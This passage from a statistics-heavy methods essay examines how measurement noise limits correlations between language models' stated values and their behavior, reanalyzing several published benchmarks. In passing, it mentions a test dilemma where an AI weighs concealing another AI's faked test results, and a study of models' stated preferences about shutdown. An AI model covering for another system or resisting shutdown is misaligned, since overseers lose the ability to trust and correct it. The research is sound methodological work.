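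| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

The mean squares calculated from this table are 512.5 for models, 4.7 for set-ups and 43.3 for the residual. The variance component for models is (512.5 − 43.3) ÷ 4, or 117.3, and the component for set-ups is (4.7 − 43.3) ÷ 5, or −7.7. The set-up component is negative because the four columns have nearly equal averages, even though individual models' scores changed a lot. Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points under map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, while Llama 4 rose by 18.8.

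Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, though the true component may be above zero but too small to detect with these data. Here the replacement is harmless, because a shift shared by all the models wouldn't affect their order. A negative estimate of the component for models is much more serious, because replacing it with zero makes the estimated reliability and ceiling zero too. The researcher can't judge any correlation against that ceiling, and needs more models or a more varied set.

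Even a positive estimate may be very imprecise. If the four set-ups count as interchangeable, the reliability of one set-up is 117.3 ÷ (117.3 + 43.3), or .73, but with only five models the 95% interval is wide, from about .32 to .96. Leaving out map-reduce would raise the reliability to .97, so deciding whether map-reduce is a replicate or a separate protocol matters more than refining the statistics.

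The invented honesty pilot shows how much the precision of the ceiling depends on the number of models. With 25 models, the true variance is estimated at 1, with a 95% interval of about .4 to 2.4. If the questionnaire's reliability is .93, this puts the ceiling for thirty dilemmas between .79 and .93, which is precise enough for planning. With five models and the same mean squares, the interval for the true variance would run from 0 to about 12, and the ceiling could be almost anything. About one in seven such pilots would give a negative estimate of the true variance. More dilemmas would help somewhat, but they can't make up for having so few models.

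Researchers can also estimate this uncertainty by resampling their data. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that language models recommend, bases its intervals on 2,000 resamples.

### Stated preferences through five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to what models say they prefer. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Hung used five prompt formats, or instruments. In one, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it gave the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another. Each model went through each instrument five times. The main analysis covers only five models because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too few usable answers.

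Hung examined how reliably the instruments measure what is distinctive about a model's preferences. The model-by-outcome component, which represents those distinctive preferences, was only .028. The component for distinctive preferences that changed with the instrument was .196, and the component for repeated runs was .328. A single run of one instrument therefore has a reliability of .028 ÷ (.028 + .196 + .328), or .05. At that reliability, the expected correlation between the answers and even a perfect measure of conduct is at most about .22.

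The full design, with five instruments and five runs, reached a reliability of .35. Doubling the runs would raise this to .38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to .52. Reaching .80 would take about 38 instruments. With a single instrument, reliability could not exceed .12, no matter how many times Hung repeated the questions.

These low figures apply to differences between models. The models also partly agreed about which outcomes were better, and that shared ordering had a component of .188. When outcomes are compared within one model, the shared ordering counts as true variance, and Hung's components imply a reliability of about .21 for one instrument used once and .65 for the full design. A study could therefore measure a model's ranking of outcomes fairly well and still be poor at showing how that ranking differs from another model's.

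It's also doubtful that the instruments are interchangeable. Asking the model to choose between outcomes and asking it to predict that choice produced nearly identical rankings (a correlation of .99). But the rankings from choices correlated at −.29 with those from an instrument that described sacrifices in words and recorded when the model stopped accepting them. If the instruments measure different things, averaging the results of 38 of them would produce a reliable score with no clear meaning.

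### Finding the largest source of error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used the same approach to find the sources of error in AI evaluations. In its statistical model, each score is an overall average plus the effects of the test item, the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the model or judge. The statistical model also includes interactions between pairs of these and two kinds of leftover noise.

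Messing treats items and wordings as random samples from larger sets, because researchers usually want their results to hold for other items and wordings. He treats temperatures and judges as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately. The calculation assumes that the wordings all measure the same thing, that interactions among three or more factors are negligible, and that the random effects are independent.

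One test of these assumptions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the error variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran long and were cut off. Scoring those as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. Messing excluded this version because it had a different answer format.

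He also analyzed AILuminate, a safety test published by MLCommons, which funded his work. Three AI judges scored 141 replies from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but differences in how the judges responded to the wordings accounted for 12.4%.

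From these components, Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running all three judges with five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the simple design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

More data can make a poor design more misleading. Messing had AI judges score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. In samples of 100 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and wording were reasonably accurate. In samples of 2,000, they included the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for one judge and wording.

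Messing's percentages show which errors affect an average score, so they don't translate directly into a ceiling on a correlation between models. A judge that scores every model lowers the ceiling only if it is harsher on some models than on others, and Messing notes that his analysis doesn't separate out this interaction between judge and model. A study of stated and enacted values would need to estimate the interaction by having several judges score every model's replies.

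### A Bayesian version

Researchers can avoid negative estimates with Bayesian statistics. They start with a range of plausible values for each component, none below zero, and use the data to update it. This gives a range of likely values for each component and for any reliability calculated from the components.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, applied this approach to language models' ratings of teaching. Sixteen models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rated four aspects of the teaching in response to three types of prompt. Hardy and Kim compared each rating with how much the teacher's students had learned and divided the variation in the squared error into 15 components.

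The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation, with a 95% interval from 2% to 18%. The type of prompt accounted for about 2%, but its interval ran from 0% to 58%. Hardy and Kim interpret this wide interval as evidence of brittleness, meaning that a prompt can occasionally introduce large errors. The simpler explanation is that they had only three types of prompt. Even when three values are measured perfectly, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from them runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it.

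They also calculated a reliability of .66 for the average error over all 16 models and three prompts. The unit of analysis was an aspect of teaching in a particular lesson, and they treated the models as repeated measurements of it. The .66 therefore measures how reliably the study identified lessons that models in general misjudge, and it isn't a ceiling for comparing one model with another.

A pilot with only three wordings has the same difficulty estimating how much wording shifts all the models' scores together. But the ceiling on a correlation across models depends on the model-by-wording component, which is how much the effect of wording differs from model to model. With 25 models and three wordings, the estimate of that component rests on 48 independent comparisons (24 × 2), compared with two for the shared shift, so even a small pilot can measure it reasonably well.

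## Agreement rates, rank orders and gap scores

The ceilings calculated so far apply to ordinary correlations. Many studies of stated and enacted values instead report measures such as how often the two match, how far apart they are, or how similar their rank orders are. Noise lowers match rates and rank correlations and raises distances, so each kind of score needs its own baseline.

### The ceiling on an agreement rate

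Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions about what it would do and then faces 100 matching dilemmas. It favors the same option in each question and its matching dilemma, but picks that option with probability .9 in the question and .8 in the dilemma. A measure's *self-agreement* is how often it gives the same answer when repeated independently.

| Comparison | Both answers favored | Neither answer favored | Agreement |
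|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with stated | .9 × .9 = .81 | .1 × .1 = .01 | .82 |
| Enacted with enacted | .8 × .8 = .64 | .2 × .2 = .04 | .68 |
| Stated with enacted | .9 × .8 = .72 | .1 × .2 = .02 | .74 |

The model should therefore contradict its stated answer on 26% of items, although its favored option never changes.

To find the ceiling for any set of items, take each item's *lean*, the probability of one option minus the probability of the other. Here the lean is .8 when stating and .6 when acting. Two independent answers agree with probability (1 + the product of their leans) ÷ 2, which gives (1 + .48) ÷ 2 = .74. Twice the agreement minus one is therefore the product of the leans or, over many items, the average product. For self-agreement, it is the average squared lean. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two lists of numbers can't exceed the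 square root of the product of their average squares. So

> 2 × cross-agreement − 1 ≤ √[(2 × stated self-agreement − 1) × (2 × enacted self-agreement − 1)]

In the example, the right-hand side is √(.64 × .36) = .48, so the ceiling on cross-agreement is .74. The formula matches the reliability ceiling, with "twice the self-agreement minus one" in place of reliability.

A researcher needs at least two runs of each item to estimate self-agreement. If nine of ten runs produce a "yes", 36 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, so self-agreement is .80. As with correlations, averaging raises the ceiling on agreement. If she compared the majority answer from nine stated runs with the majority answer from nine enacted runs, the expected mismatch would drop from 26% to about 2%.

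People, too, make the same choice between risky options only about 75–85% of the time when they face it again, according to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026). If two measures each gave the same answer 80% of the time when repeated, we would expect their answers to differ from each other at least a fifth of the time.

### Below the ceiling with the same favored answers

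An agreement rate can also be below the ceiling when the model favors the same option in stating and acting on every item. Suppose that on half of the items the model picks its favored option with probability .95 when stating and .55 when acting, and on the other half these probabilities are reversed. Both measures have a self-agreement of .705, so the ceiling is also .705. But the expected cross-agreement is only .545, because on every item the model picks its favored option almost always on one measure and only slightly more than half the time on the other. The shortfall therefore shows that the strength of the model's preferences differs between stating and acting, without showing that it ever favors a different option.

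Economists face the same problem when they compare people's choices between two gambles with the prices people put on them. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that people with stable preferences need not favor the safer gamble equally often under both methods. Under the study's basic assumptions, each person's probability of favoring it only has to be on the same side of one half in both. In 70–80% of the experiments they reanalyzed, more people chose the safer gamble than priced it higher, which researchers had usually read as evidence of inconsistency. But even under the study's strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments in one collection and 12% in another differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

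O'Donoghue and colleagues got a different result with richer data, which linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations. Assuming normally distributed noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations had no consistent direction overall, so comparing percentages can easily miss an inconsistency that item-by-item data would reveal.

For a language model, the equivalent is to run each item many times on both measures. If the model favors the same option on both, the expected agreement on that item can't be below .50. Agreement reliably below .50 therefore means the model favors one option when asked what it values and the other when it acts.

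### True-and-error models

Decision researchers have tried to separate error from real differences in preference since the early studies of *preference reversal*, in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, describes an error model that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed in 1971. Each person truly prefers one bet, chooses the wrong one with probability *r* and prices the wrong one higher with probability *s*. Choice and price then agree with probability

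> (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*) + *r* × *s*

With error rates of .2 and .1, this is .74, as in the honesty example.

Later *true-and-error* models estimate the error rates from repetitions. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks. Two different answers to the same problem in one block must therefore involve an error. If the error rate is *e*, two answers to the same problem in a block differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*).

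For a language model, this method can predict the agreement rate rather than only set an upper limit on it. Suppose two stated runs differ on 18% of items and two enacted runs differ on 32%. The error rates are then .1 and .2, and agreement should be .74 if the true preferences match on every item. On items where the true preferences are opposite, agreement should be .26. An observed agreement of .62 is a quarter of the way from .74 to .26, so the true preferences would differ on a quarter of the items.

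That estimate assumes the same error rate for every item, which is unlikely when some choices are easy for a model and others are nearly tied. A constant error rate did particularly badly on its own in the studies of human choice that Braga reviews. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) uses a more flexible version with two error rates for each problem, which took 220 people answering every problem four times. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) describes a version that estimates how much of the time one person truly holds each set of preferences.

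Allowing for error doesn't always make an inconsistency disappear. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected their own error model because it didn't fit their data. Birnbaum and Bahra found that, even after correcting for random error, most people chose gambles that were plainly worse than the alternative.

### ValueActionLens

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) presents ValueActionLens, the best-known attempt to measure the gap by matching answers. It covers 56 values, such as honesty, loyalty and social power, from a psychological theory of human values. These are tested in 132 scenarios, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. For each of the 7,392 pairs of value and scenario, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

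Shen and colleagues gave seven models two tasks. In the stated task, a model answered as someone from, say, Nigeria and rated its agreement with a value in the context of health. In the action task, it chose between two actions. The researchers used eight prompts for each task, averaged the responses and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

The headline scores look poor. The measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and the models' overall scores ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to .56 for GPT-4o-mini. But the two tasks mismatched in only 14–19% of cases. The scores look so different because F1 leaves out the most common outcome, agreement with the value in both tasks:

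> F1 = 2 × both disagree ÷ (2 × both disagree + mismatches)

GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches, so an F1 of .56 implies about 740 cases of disagreement in both tasks and about 5,500 of agreement in both. If the researchers had treated "agree" as the category of interest, its F1 would have been about .91, and GPT-3.5-turbo's would have been about .89. (These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over topics.)

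The low match rate measured by F1 is therefore partly a result of the scoring, but the raw match rate overstates agreement. If a model agrees with 75% of values in each task, its answers would match in 62.5% of cases by chance. All seven models matched more often than that.

Shen and colleagues don't report a reliability for either task, so their study doesn't show how much of the remaining mismatch is noise. They do report two other measures of consistency. They ran each prompt ten times on a subset of the data, at a temperature of 0.2, and report less than 5% variation. They also report that the eight prompts gave the most common answer 91–98% of the time in the stated task and 89–94% in the action task.

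GPT-4o-mini's self-agreement across the eight prompts was .946 for stated answers and .914 for actions. Noise could explain almost none of its mismatches or all of them, depending on how the noise is spread across cases. If every case were equally noisy, averaging the eight prompts would remove nearly all of the error, and noise would cause under 1% of cases to mismatch. Suppose instead that most cases are perfectly stable and the rest are toss-ups. In eight tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up 64% of the time on average, so about 15% of stated answers and 24% of actions would have to be toss-ups to produce the reported figures. About half of the cases with a toss-up on either side would mismatch by chance, or up to 19% of all cases, which is more than the 15.5% observed. Publishing self-agreement for each case would show how much of the mismatch noise explains.

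GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches are easier to interpret. In 1,385 of the 1,421, the model stated disagreement with a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Its stated answers were 98% consistent across prompts, yet its actions contradicted about 90% of its stated disagreements. Random error in the action task would reverse at most half of them, so something systematic must have caused the other mismatches, although it might be the way the model uses the answer scale.

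Another source of noise is actions that don't correctly express the intended attitude. People from nine of the countries checked a sample and judged that 88% of the actions did so correctly. The other 12% could produce a mismatch even if the model was entirely consistent. Repeating the prompts can't reveal this noise, because each case has only one pair of actions and the same mismatch would occur in every run.

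The comparison of countries also depends on which cases are in the sample. GPT-4o-mini's F1 ranged from .47 for the Philippines to .67 for the United States. With 616 cases per country, each score has a standard error of about .04, so twelve countries with the same true F1 would still differ by about .13 from highest to lowest by chance. The exact order of the countries therefore means little. But the average F1 was .61 for North America, Europe and Australia and .52 for Asia and Africa. That difference is about four standard errors, so it is probably real for this model and set of actions.

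### Distances are never negative

A match rate counts a narrow miss the same as a complete contradiction, so many studies also report the distance between the two scores. Because this distance ignores sign, errors in opposite directions don't cancel when the distances are averaged.

Suppose that a model's stated and enacted scores for honesty have the same true value, and both have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of *s*. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. The average size of a normally distributed difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about .80, times its standard deviation. So

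> average distance from noise alone = 2*s* ÷ √π ≈ 1.13*s*

If *s* is .10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance will be about .11 even for a model whose stated values and behavior agree perfectly.

Subtracting .11 from an observed distance doesn't work well because real gaps and errors don't add up in a simple way. Their squares do:

> average squared distance = average squared true gap + error variance of the stated measure + error variance of the enacted measure

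If the average squared distance is .05 and the two error variances are .01 and .02, subtracting the error variances leaves .02. The typical size of the true gap is the square root of .02, or about .14. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be √.05, or about .22.

The two scores also need comparable scales. ValueActionLens compares an average rating with the share of prompts in which the model chose an action. Suppose its four ratings are spaced evenly from 0 to 1. If a model always answers "agree" instead of "strongly agree" and always chooses the agreeing action, the distance between its two scores is .33 without any contradiction or random error.

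### Why the largest gaps shrink

Shen and colleagues ranked all 56 values by distance within each country to see which had the largest gaps, and highlighted the top and bottom ten for the Philippines and the United States.

Such a ranking favors values with large measurement errors. Suppose that none of the 56 values has a true gap and *s* is .10, so the average distance is .11. The largest distance will be about .36, and the ten largest will average about .25. If someone repeated the measurement, the average for those ten values would fall back to .11, and the new top ten would include only about two of them. Finding different values at the top in two countries is therefore weak evidence of a cultural difference.

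Real gaps reappear in new data. GPT-4o-mini had pronounced gaps for "Independent", "Choosing Own Goals" and "Moderate" in several countries, and each country had its own set of actions, which makes these gaps harder to attribute to luck. But "Choosing Own Goals" had the largest gap in the Philippines and a small one in the United States, and confirming that difference would require a second set of actions. Researchers can select the largest gaps using half of the scenarios and report their size in the other half.

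### Eleven answers against five

The noise in a distance depends heavily on the number of answers behind each score. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared answers to 23 general questions, on subjects such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, with choices in 124 specific situations, an average of 5.4 per question. Each general question had 11 wordings. The stated preference was the share of answers that favored a principle, and the revealed preference was the share of choices that favored it in the matching situations.

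The average difference between the two shares was .371 for GPT-4.1 and .355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues don't compare these figures with a noise baseline, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If a model favored a principle with the same probability in both formats, noise alone would produce an expected difference of about .13 for a probability of .9, .17 for .8 and .21 for .5. Such noise could therefore account for between a third and just over half of the reported average. The remainder is large enough to suggest that the situations changed the models' choices.

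In one situation, an autonomous car can save five people by hitting one. In another, saving them means hitting two. GPT-4.1 said that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it chose to swerve in the first situation but not in the second. The study counts this as a deviation, though the general question was only about sacrificing one. Another general question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, so the answer doesn't state the model's own preference.

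The study's other measure, *KL divergence*, is even more sensitive to noise. It grows very large when a model in a specific situation chooses an option that it almost never chose in the general questions. A stated share of zero would make it infinite, so Gu and colleagues add .001 to the stated share. If a model always chooses an option that it never stated, the score is log₁₀(1 ÷ .001), or 3.0, which is the highest in the study. If one of the 11 general answers had gone the other way, the score would be 1.04.

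GPT-4.1 averaged .697 on this measure and Gemini .424. Gu and colleagues conclude from this that context affects GPT's underlying principles more strongly. But with only 23 questions and so much variation between them, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, and a few answers could easily account for it.

### How near-ties scramble a ranking

Rank correlations avoid the problem of incompatible scales because they use only the order of the values. Spearman's rank correlation is

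> ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of values. When scores are well spread out, noise lowers it about as much as an ordinary correlation. But ranking also makes tiny differences look as large as big ones. Two values that score .501 and .500 are a full rank apart.

Suppose a model clearly puts two of 16 values at the top and two at the bottom, and is indifferent among the other 12. Any measurement error, however small, decides the order of those 12. Between two measurements, each of the 12 moves by an average of four places, and the expected rank correlation across all 16 values is only .58. If the ties are exact, more precise measurements don't help, because the model has no order among those 12 to discover.

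Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, in two ways. For the stated ranking, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose between every pair of values, in both orders and with five question templates. For the revealed ranking, the models chose between two actions in each of the 3,000 dilemmas in the AIRiskDilemmas dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labeled the values behind each action. In one dilemma, an AI system has to decide whether to conceal another AI's faked test results, because exposing them would halt promising medical trials.

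The evaluation method, LitmusValues, treats each dilemma as a match between the values behind two actions. The values behind the action the model chooses win. The method uses the results to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as is done for chess players, and ranks the values by rating.

Stated and revealed rankings correlated at −.115 for GPT-4o and −.318 for Claude. Chiu and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, so a rough ceiling is possible:

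| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha across five stated templates | .629 | .550 |
| Alpha across five dilemma contexts | .692 | .762 |
| Ceiling for one template and one context | .66 | .65 |
| Ceiling for five of each | .91 | .90 |
| Observed rank correlation | −.115 | −.318 |

These ceilings are approximate because they treat alpha as the reliability of one template or one context. But if the true rankings were identical and the ceiling were .65, a correlation across 16 values would rarely fall below about .2 by chance. Variation between templates and contexts doesn't explain either result.

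Near-ties don't explain them either. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their stated values and 1st in their actions, which by itself lowers the correlation by .25. A consistent labeling error might explain them, because it would affect every context in the same way and leave alpha high. Most actions also express several values, so privacy could rate highly because it often appears alongside a value that decided the choice.

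The revealed rankings were more consistent than the stated ones for both models, whereas Contreras found the opposite when he compared models. These rankings compare values within a single model, and each context pools the results of many dilemmas.

A model may also have no single ranking to recover. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the common assumption that a model has one score for each option and that inconsistent choices come from random noise added to those scores. For every combination of model and dataset, the choices were significantly more circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) than such noise would produce. If a model has several orderings, a low rank correlation could mean that it uses different ones when stating its values and when acting.

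### When neutral answers are allowed

In most of these studies the model has to pick a side. Gu and colleagues dropped Claude from their analysis because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions anyway. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, made neutrality an official option. They gave 24 models the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from LitmusValues under three protocols:

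| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about .2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about .7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral answers, "equal" and "it depends", when calculating the rankings. Models gave these answers in 48% to 100% of stated comparisons.

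Neutral options, such as "equal", may filter out weak preferences. In a forced choice, a model with no real preference between two values still has to pick one, which adds noise to the ranking. When the model can answer "equal" instead, only its clear preferences remain, and these should predict its behavior better.

Removing noise from the stated measure is unlikely to fully explain Llama's increase from .2 to .7. A correlation rises with the square root of the measure's reliability, so noise removal alone would require reliability to increase about twelvefold. Since reliability can't exceed 1, the forced-choice ranking would need to have had a reliability of .08 or less. In Chiu and colleagues' data, a single forced-choice template had a reliability of .55 for Claude and .63 for GPT-4o. Removing all the noise from a measure with a reliability of .55 would raise a correlation of .2 only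 to .27. Llama's forced choices may have been far noisier, but their reliability isn't reported. With only 16 values, the correlation of .2 itself has a 95% interval from about −.3 to .6.

The neutral option can also be read as changing the question, which would make it a protocol under Li and Ni's rule. It also changes the scoring, because the stated ranking uses each value's share of wins in the non-neutral comparisons, so values are no longer scored against the same opponents. For example, a value that the model judges equal to 13 others and better than the two weakest wins all of its counted comparisons and ranks at the top.

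The collapse in correlation under the third protocol may have more to do with noise. Dropping weak choices from the dilemmas should have raised the correlation further if doing so always removed noise. But many models chose neutral answers in most dilemmas, and Mahajan and colleagues excluded a model only if it did so more than 99% of the time. A model that is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves 60 choices from which to rank 16 values. Its ranking would be very unreliable, and a correlation near zero would be weak evidence about whether it acts on its values. The remaining dilemmas are also unusual, because the model found one action clearly better in each.

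Mahajan and colleagues ran all the models at temperature zero and give this as a reason to trust the rankings. But this setting only makes near-ties come out in the same order each time the test is repeated.

Reanalyzing the forced choices could help separate the two readings. The researcher would keep only the pairs of values on which the model showed a clear preference when a neutral answer was allowed, then recalculate the ranking from its forced answers to those pairs. If the correlation with conduct rose to about .7, dropping the weak comparisons would be enough to explain the improvement, either because it reduces noise or because it changes which values each one is compared with. If the correlation stayed near .2, offering a neutral option must have changed the model's answers even where it had a clear preference.

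## Correcting a correlation for noise

Suppose the researcher finishes her study of 25 models and finds a correlation of .30 between stated and enacted honesty. Dividing it by the reliability ceiling gives an estimate of the correlation between the true scores. This is the *correction for attenuation*:

> corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If she ran one wording and one dilemma thirty times each, the reliabilities were .76 and .20, and the corrected correlation is .30 ÷ .39, or .77. If she spread the same number of calls over six wordings and thirty dilemmas, the reliabilities were .93 and .83, and the corrected correlation is .30 ÷ .88, or .34. So an observed correlation of .30 can occur when what the models say and what they do agree fairly closely, or when there is a real gap between them.

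The correction doesn't reduce sampling error. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95% interval from −.11 to .62. Even with the reliabilities known exactly, dividing both ends by the ceiling gives −.28 to 1.59 for the first design and −.12 to .71 for the second. The first interval includes everything from a slight negative relation to perfect agreement. The second excludes perfect agreement, but both include zero, because dividing an interval that contains zero by a positive number leaves zero inside it. A corrected .77 is therefore no stronger evidence of a relationship than the original .30.

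### Choosing the reliabilities

The formula is valid only if the errors in the two measures are independent. The reliabilities must also account for every kind of noise the researcher wants to remove, and they must apply to scores based on the same number of repetitions as the scores she correlated.

Correcting a correlation with a reliability based on the wrong number of repetitions can produce an error large enough to notice. In the original honesty example, a correlation of .30 based on ten dilemmas corrects to .53. If the researcher uses the reliability of a single dilemma instead, it corrects to 1.3, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

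The wrong kind of reliability is harder to spot. Many questionnaire studies report *Cronbach's alpha*, which comes from a single administration of the test. For *k* items,

> alpha = [*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)]

Alpha is high when item scores rise and fall together across models, which can happen for reasons unrelated to honesty. If some models tend to pick the first option and all twenty items list the options in the same order, this tendency will shift those models' scores in the same direction on every item and raise alpha.

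Suppose the true variance in stated honesty is 1, the models' differing reactions to the answer format add .5, and item noise adds .1 to the variance of the average score. Alpha would be about 1.5 ÷ 1.6, or .94, but the reliability across formats would be only 1 ÷ 1.6, or .63. If the enacted measure has a reliability of .40, an observed correlation of .30 corrects to .49 using alpha and to .60 using the reliability across formats.

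Alpha can also be too low. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave language models 272 Taiwanese students' answers to one questionnaire and had the models predict each student's answers to six others. They then compared the correlations between scales in the models' predictions with those in the students' own answers. If the models' correlations are plotted against the students', a slope above 1 suggests that the models exaggerate the human correlations. But noise in the students' answers shrinks the human correlations, and this alone could raise the slope above 1.

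To check, Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations using alpha. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the average corrected slope was 1.26, so the exaggeration seemed real. When they repeated the calculation with 16 subscales instead of seven whole scales, the average fell to .79, which would mean the models understate the human correlations. Several subscales had only two items and alphas between .30 and .60, and they attribute the drop to these unstable figures. With only the five subscales whose alpha was at least .80, the average was 1.30.

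Hsu and colleagues left the models' side uncorrected, arguing that a model's answers have no equivalent of a respondent's measurement error. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) had earlier made the same one-sided correction and found slopes close to 1.0. The argument is reasonable for noise between runs, since Hsu and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, but it doesn't account for noise from prompt wording. When they changed the prompt and the method of reading answers for one model, its uncorrected slope ranged from 1.33 to 1.50. If independent noise of this kind also shrinks the models' correlations, correcting both sides would raise the slopes in both studies.

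Researchers studying values may also be tempted to correct only for noise in the enacted measure, because questionnaire scores are often almost identical from run to run. Suppose the enacted measure has a reliability of .40 and the questionnaire has a reliability of .50 across wordings. If the researcher treats the questionnaire as free of noise, an observed correlation of .30 becomes .47. Correcting for noise in both measures gives .67.

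### Errors that both measures share

If a model answers the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation, a random slip in its early answers can carry over into its later conduct. An odd phrase can affect both measures if it appears in a questionnaire item and in the matching dilemma. A judge that scores both the model's written self-description and its conduct may favor the same models twice. In each case the errors correlate, and the corrected value becomes

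> corrected correlation = true correlation + error correlation × √[(1 − reliability of X) × (1 − reliability of Y) ÷ (reliability of X × reliability of Y)]

The extra term from shared errors is much larger for noisy measures, which also need a larger correction. An error correlation of .20 adds .22 to the corrected value when the reliabilities are .76 and .20, but only .02 when they are .93 and .83.

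Li and Ni measured such an error correlation in two scores of how hard an image is for a neural network to classify. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at .28. In a simulation with a true correlation of .70 and two runs, an error correlation of .30 raised the estimate by .15, and an error correlation of .60 raised it by .29. Each doubling of the number of runs halved these increases.

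Shared errors can also lower a correlation. In another simulation, Li and Ni tracked objects using noisy position readings. One bad reading makes one step look too long and the next too short, so steady motion looked like constant reversal. Dividing by a reliability can't remove this bias, because the bias is added to the estimate and division only rescales it. Li and Ni instead compared each step in one set of readings with the next step in an independent set before correcting for noise. This reduced the average error from .44 to .0007.

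The same remedy works for values. The researcher can run the questionnaire and the dilemmas in separate conversations, write them in different words and have different judges score them. If she suspects that some shared error remains, she can calculate how large it would have to be to matter. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026), a guide to noisy data in economics and political science, recommends trying a range of possible correlations between the measurement error and the outcome, and reporting the range of results. It examines one finding, about bureaucracy and economic growth, that could no longer be distinguished from zero once that correlation reached about .15. In the honesty study, error correlations between −.20 and .20 would put the corrected value between .55 and .99 for the noisy design, and between .32 and .37 for the precise one.

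### Impossible correlations

The researcher has to estimate the reliabilities from data, and when an estimate is near zero, a small error in it can greatly change the corrected correlation. If the questionnaire's reliability is .80 and the dilemmas' is .20, an observed correlation of .30 corrects to .75. If she estimates the .20 as .05, the result is 1.50. If she estimates it as zero or below, the correction cannot be calculated. With 25 models and three repetitions, a measure with a true reliability of .20 would produce an estimate of zero or below in about 28% of studies.

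Reliabilities this low do occur. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared AI judges with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. They split the workers' ratings in half to estimate how reliably the averages distinguished occupations, and the result was .093. Correcting for a reliability of .093 would turn a correlation of .30 into .98, even if the judge's scores contained no noise.

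Li and Ni show how badly the correction can perform on real data. They used CIFAR-100, a standard image collection with 100 classes and about 500 training images per class. They trained a network twice and calculated the two difficulty scores for every image. One score measures how wrong the network is early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. Within each class, they correlated the two scores and applied Spearman's correction.

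The corrected correlation was greater than 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. That number almost certainly arose because Li and Ni substituted a tiny positive value when the product of the two reliabilities was zero or negative, since the formula would otherwise have no answer. Some estimated reliabilities were as low as −.06.

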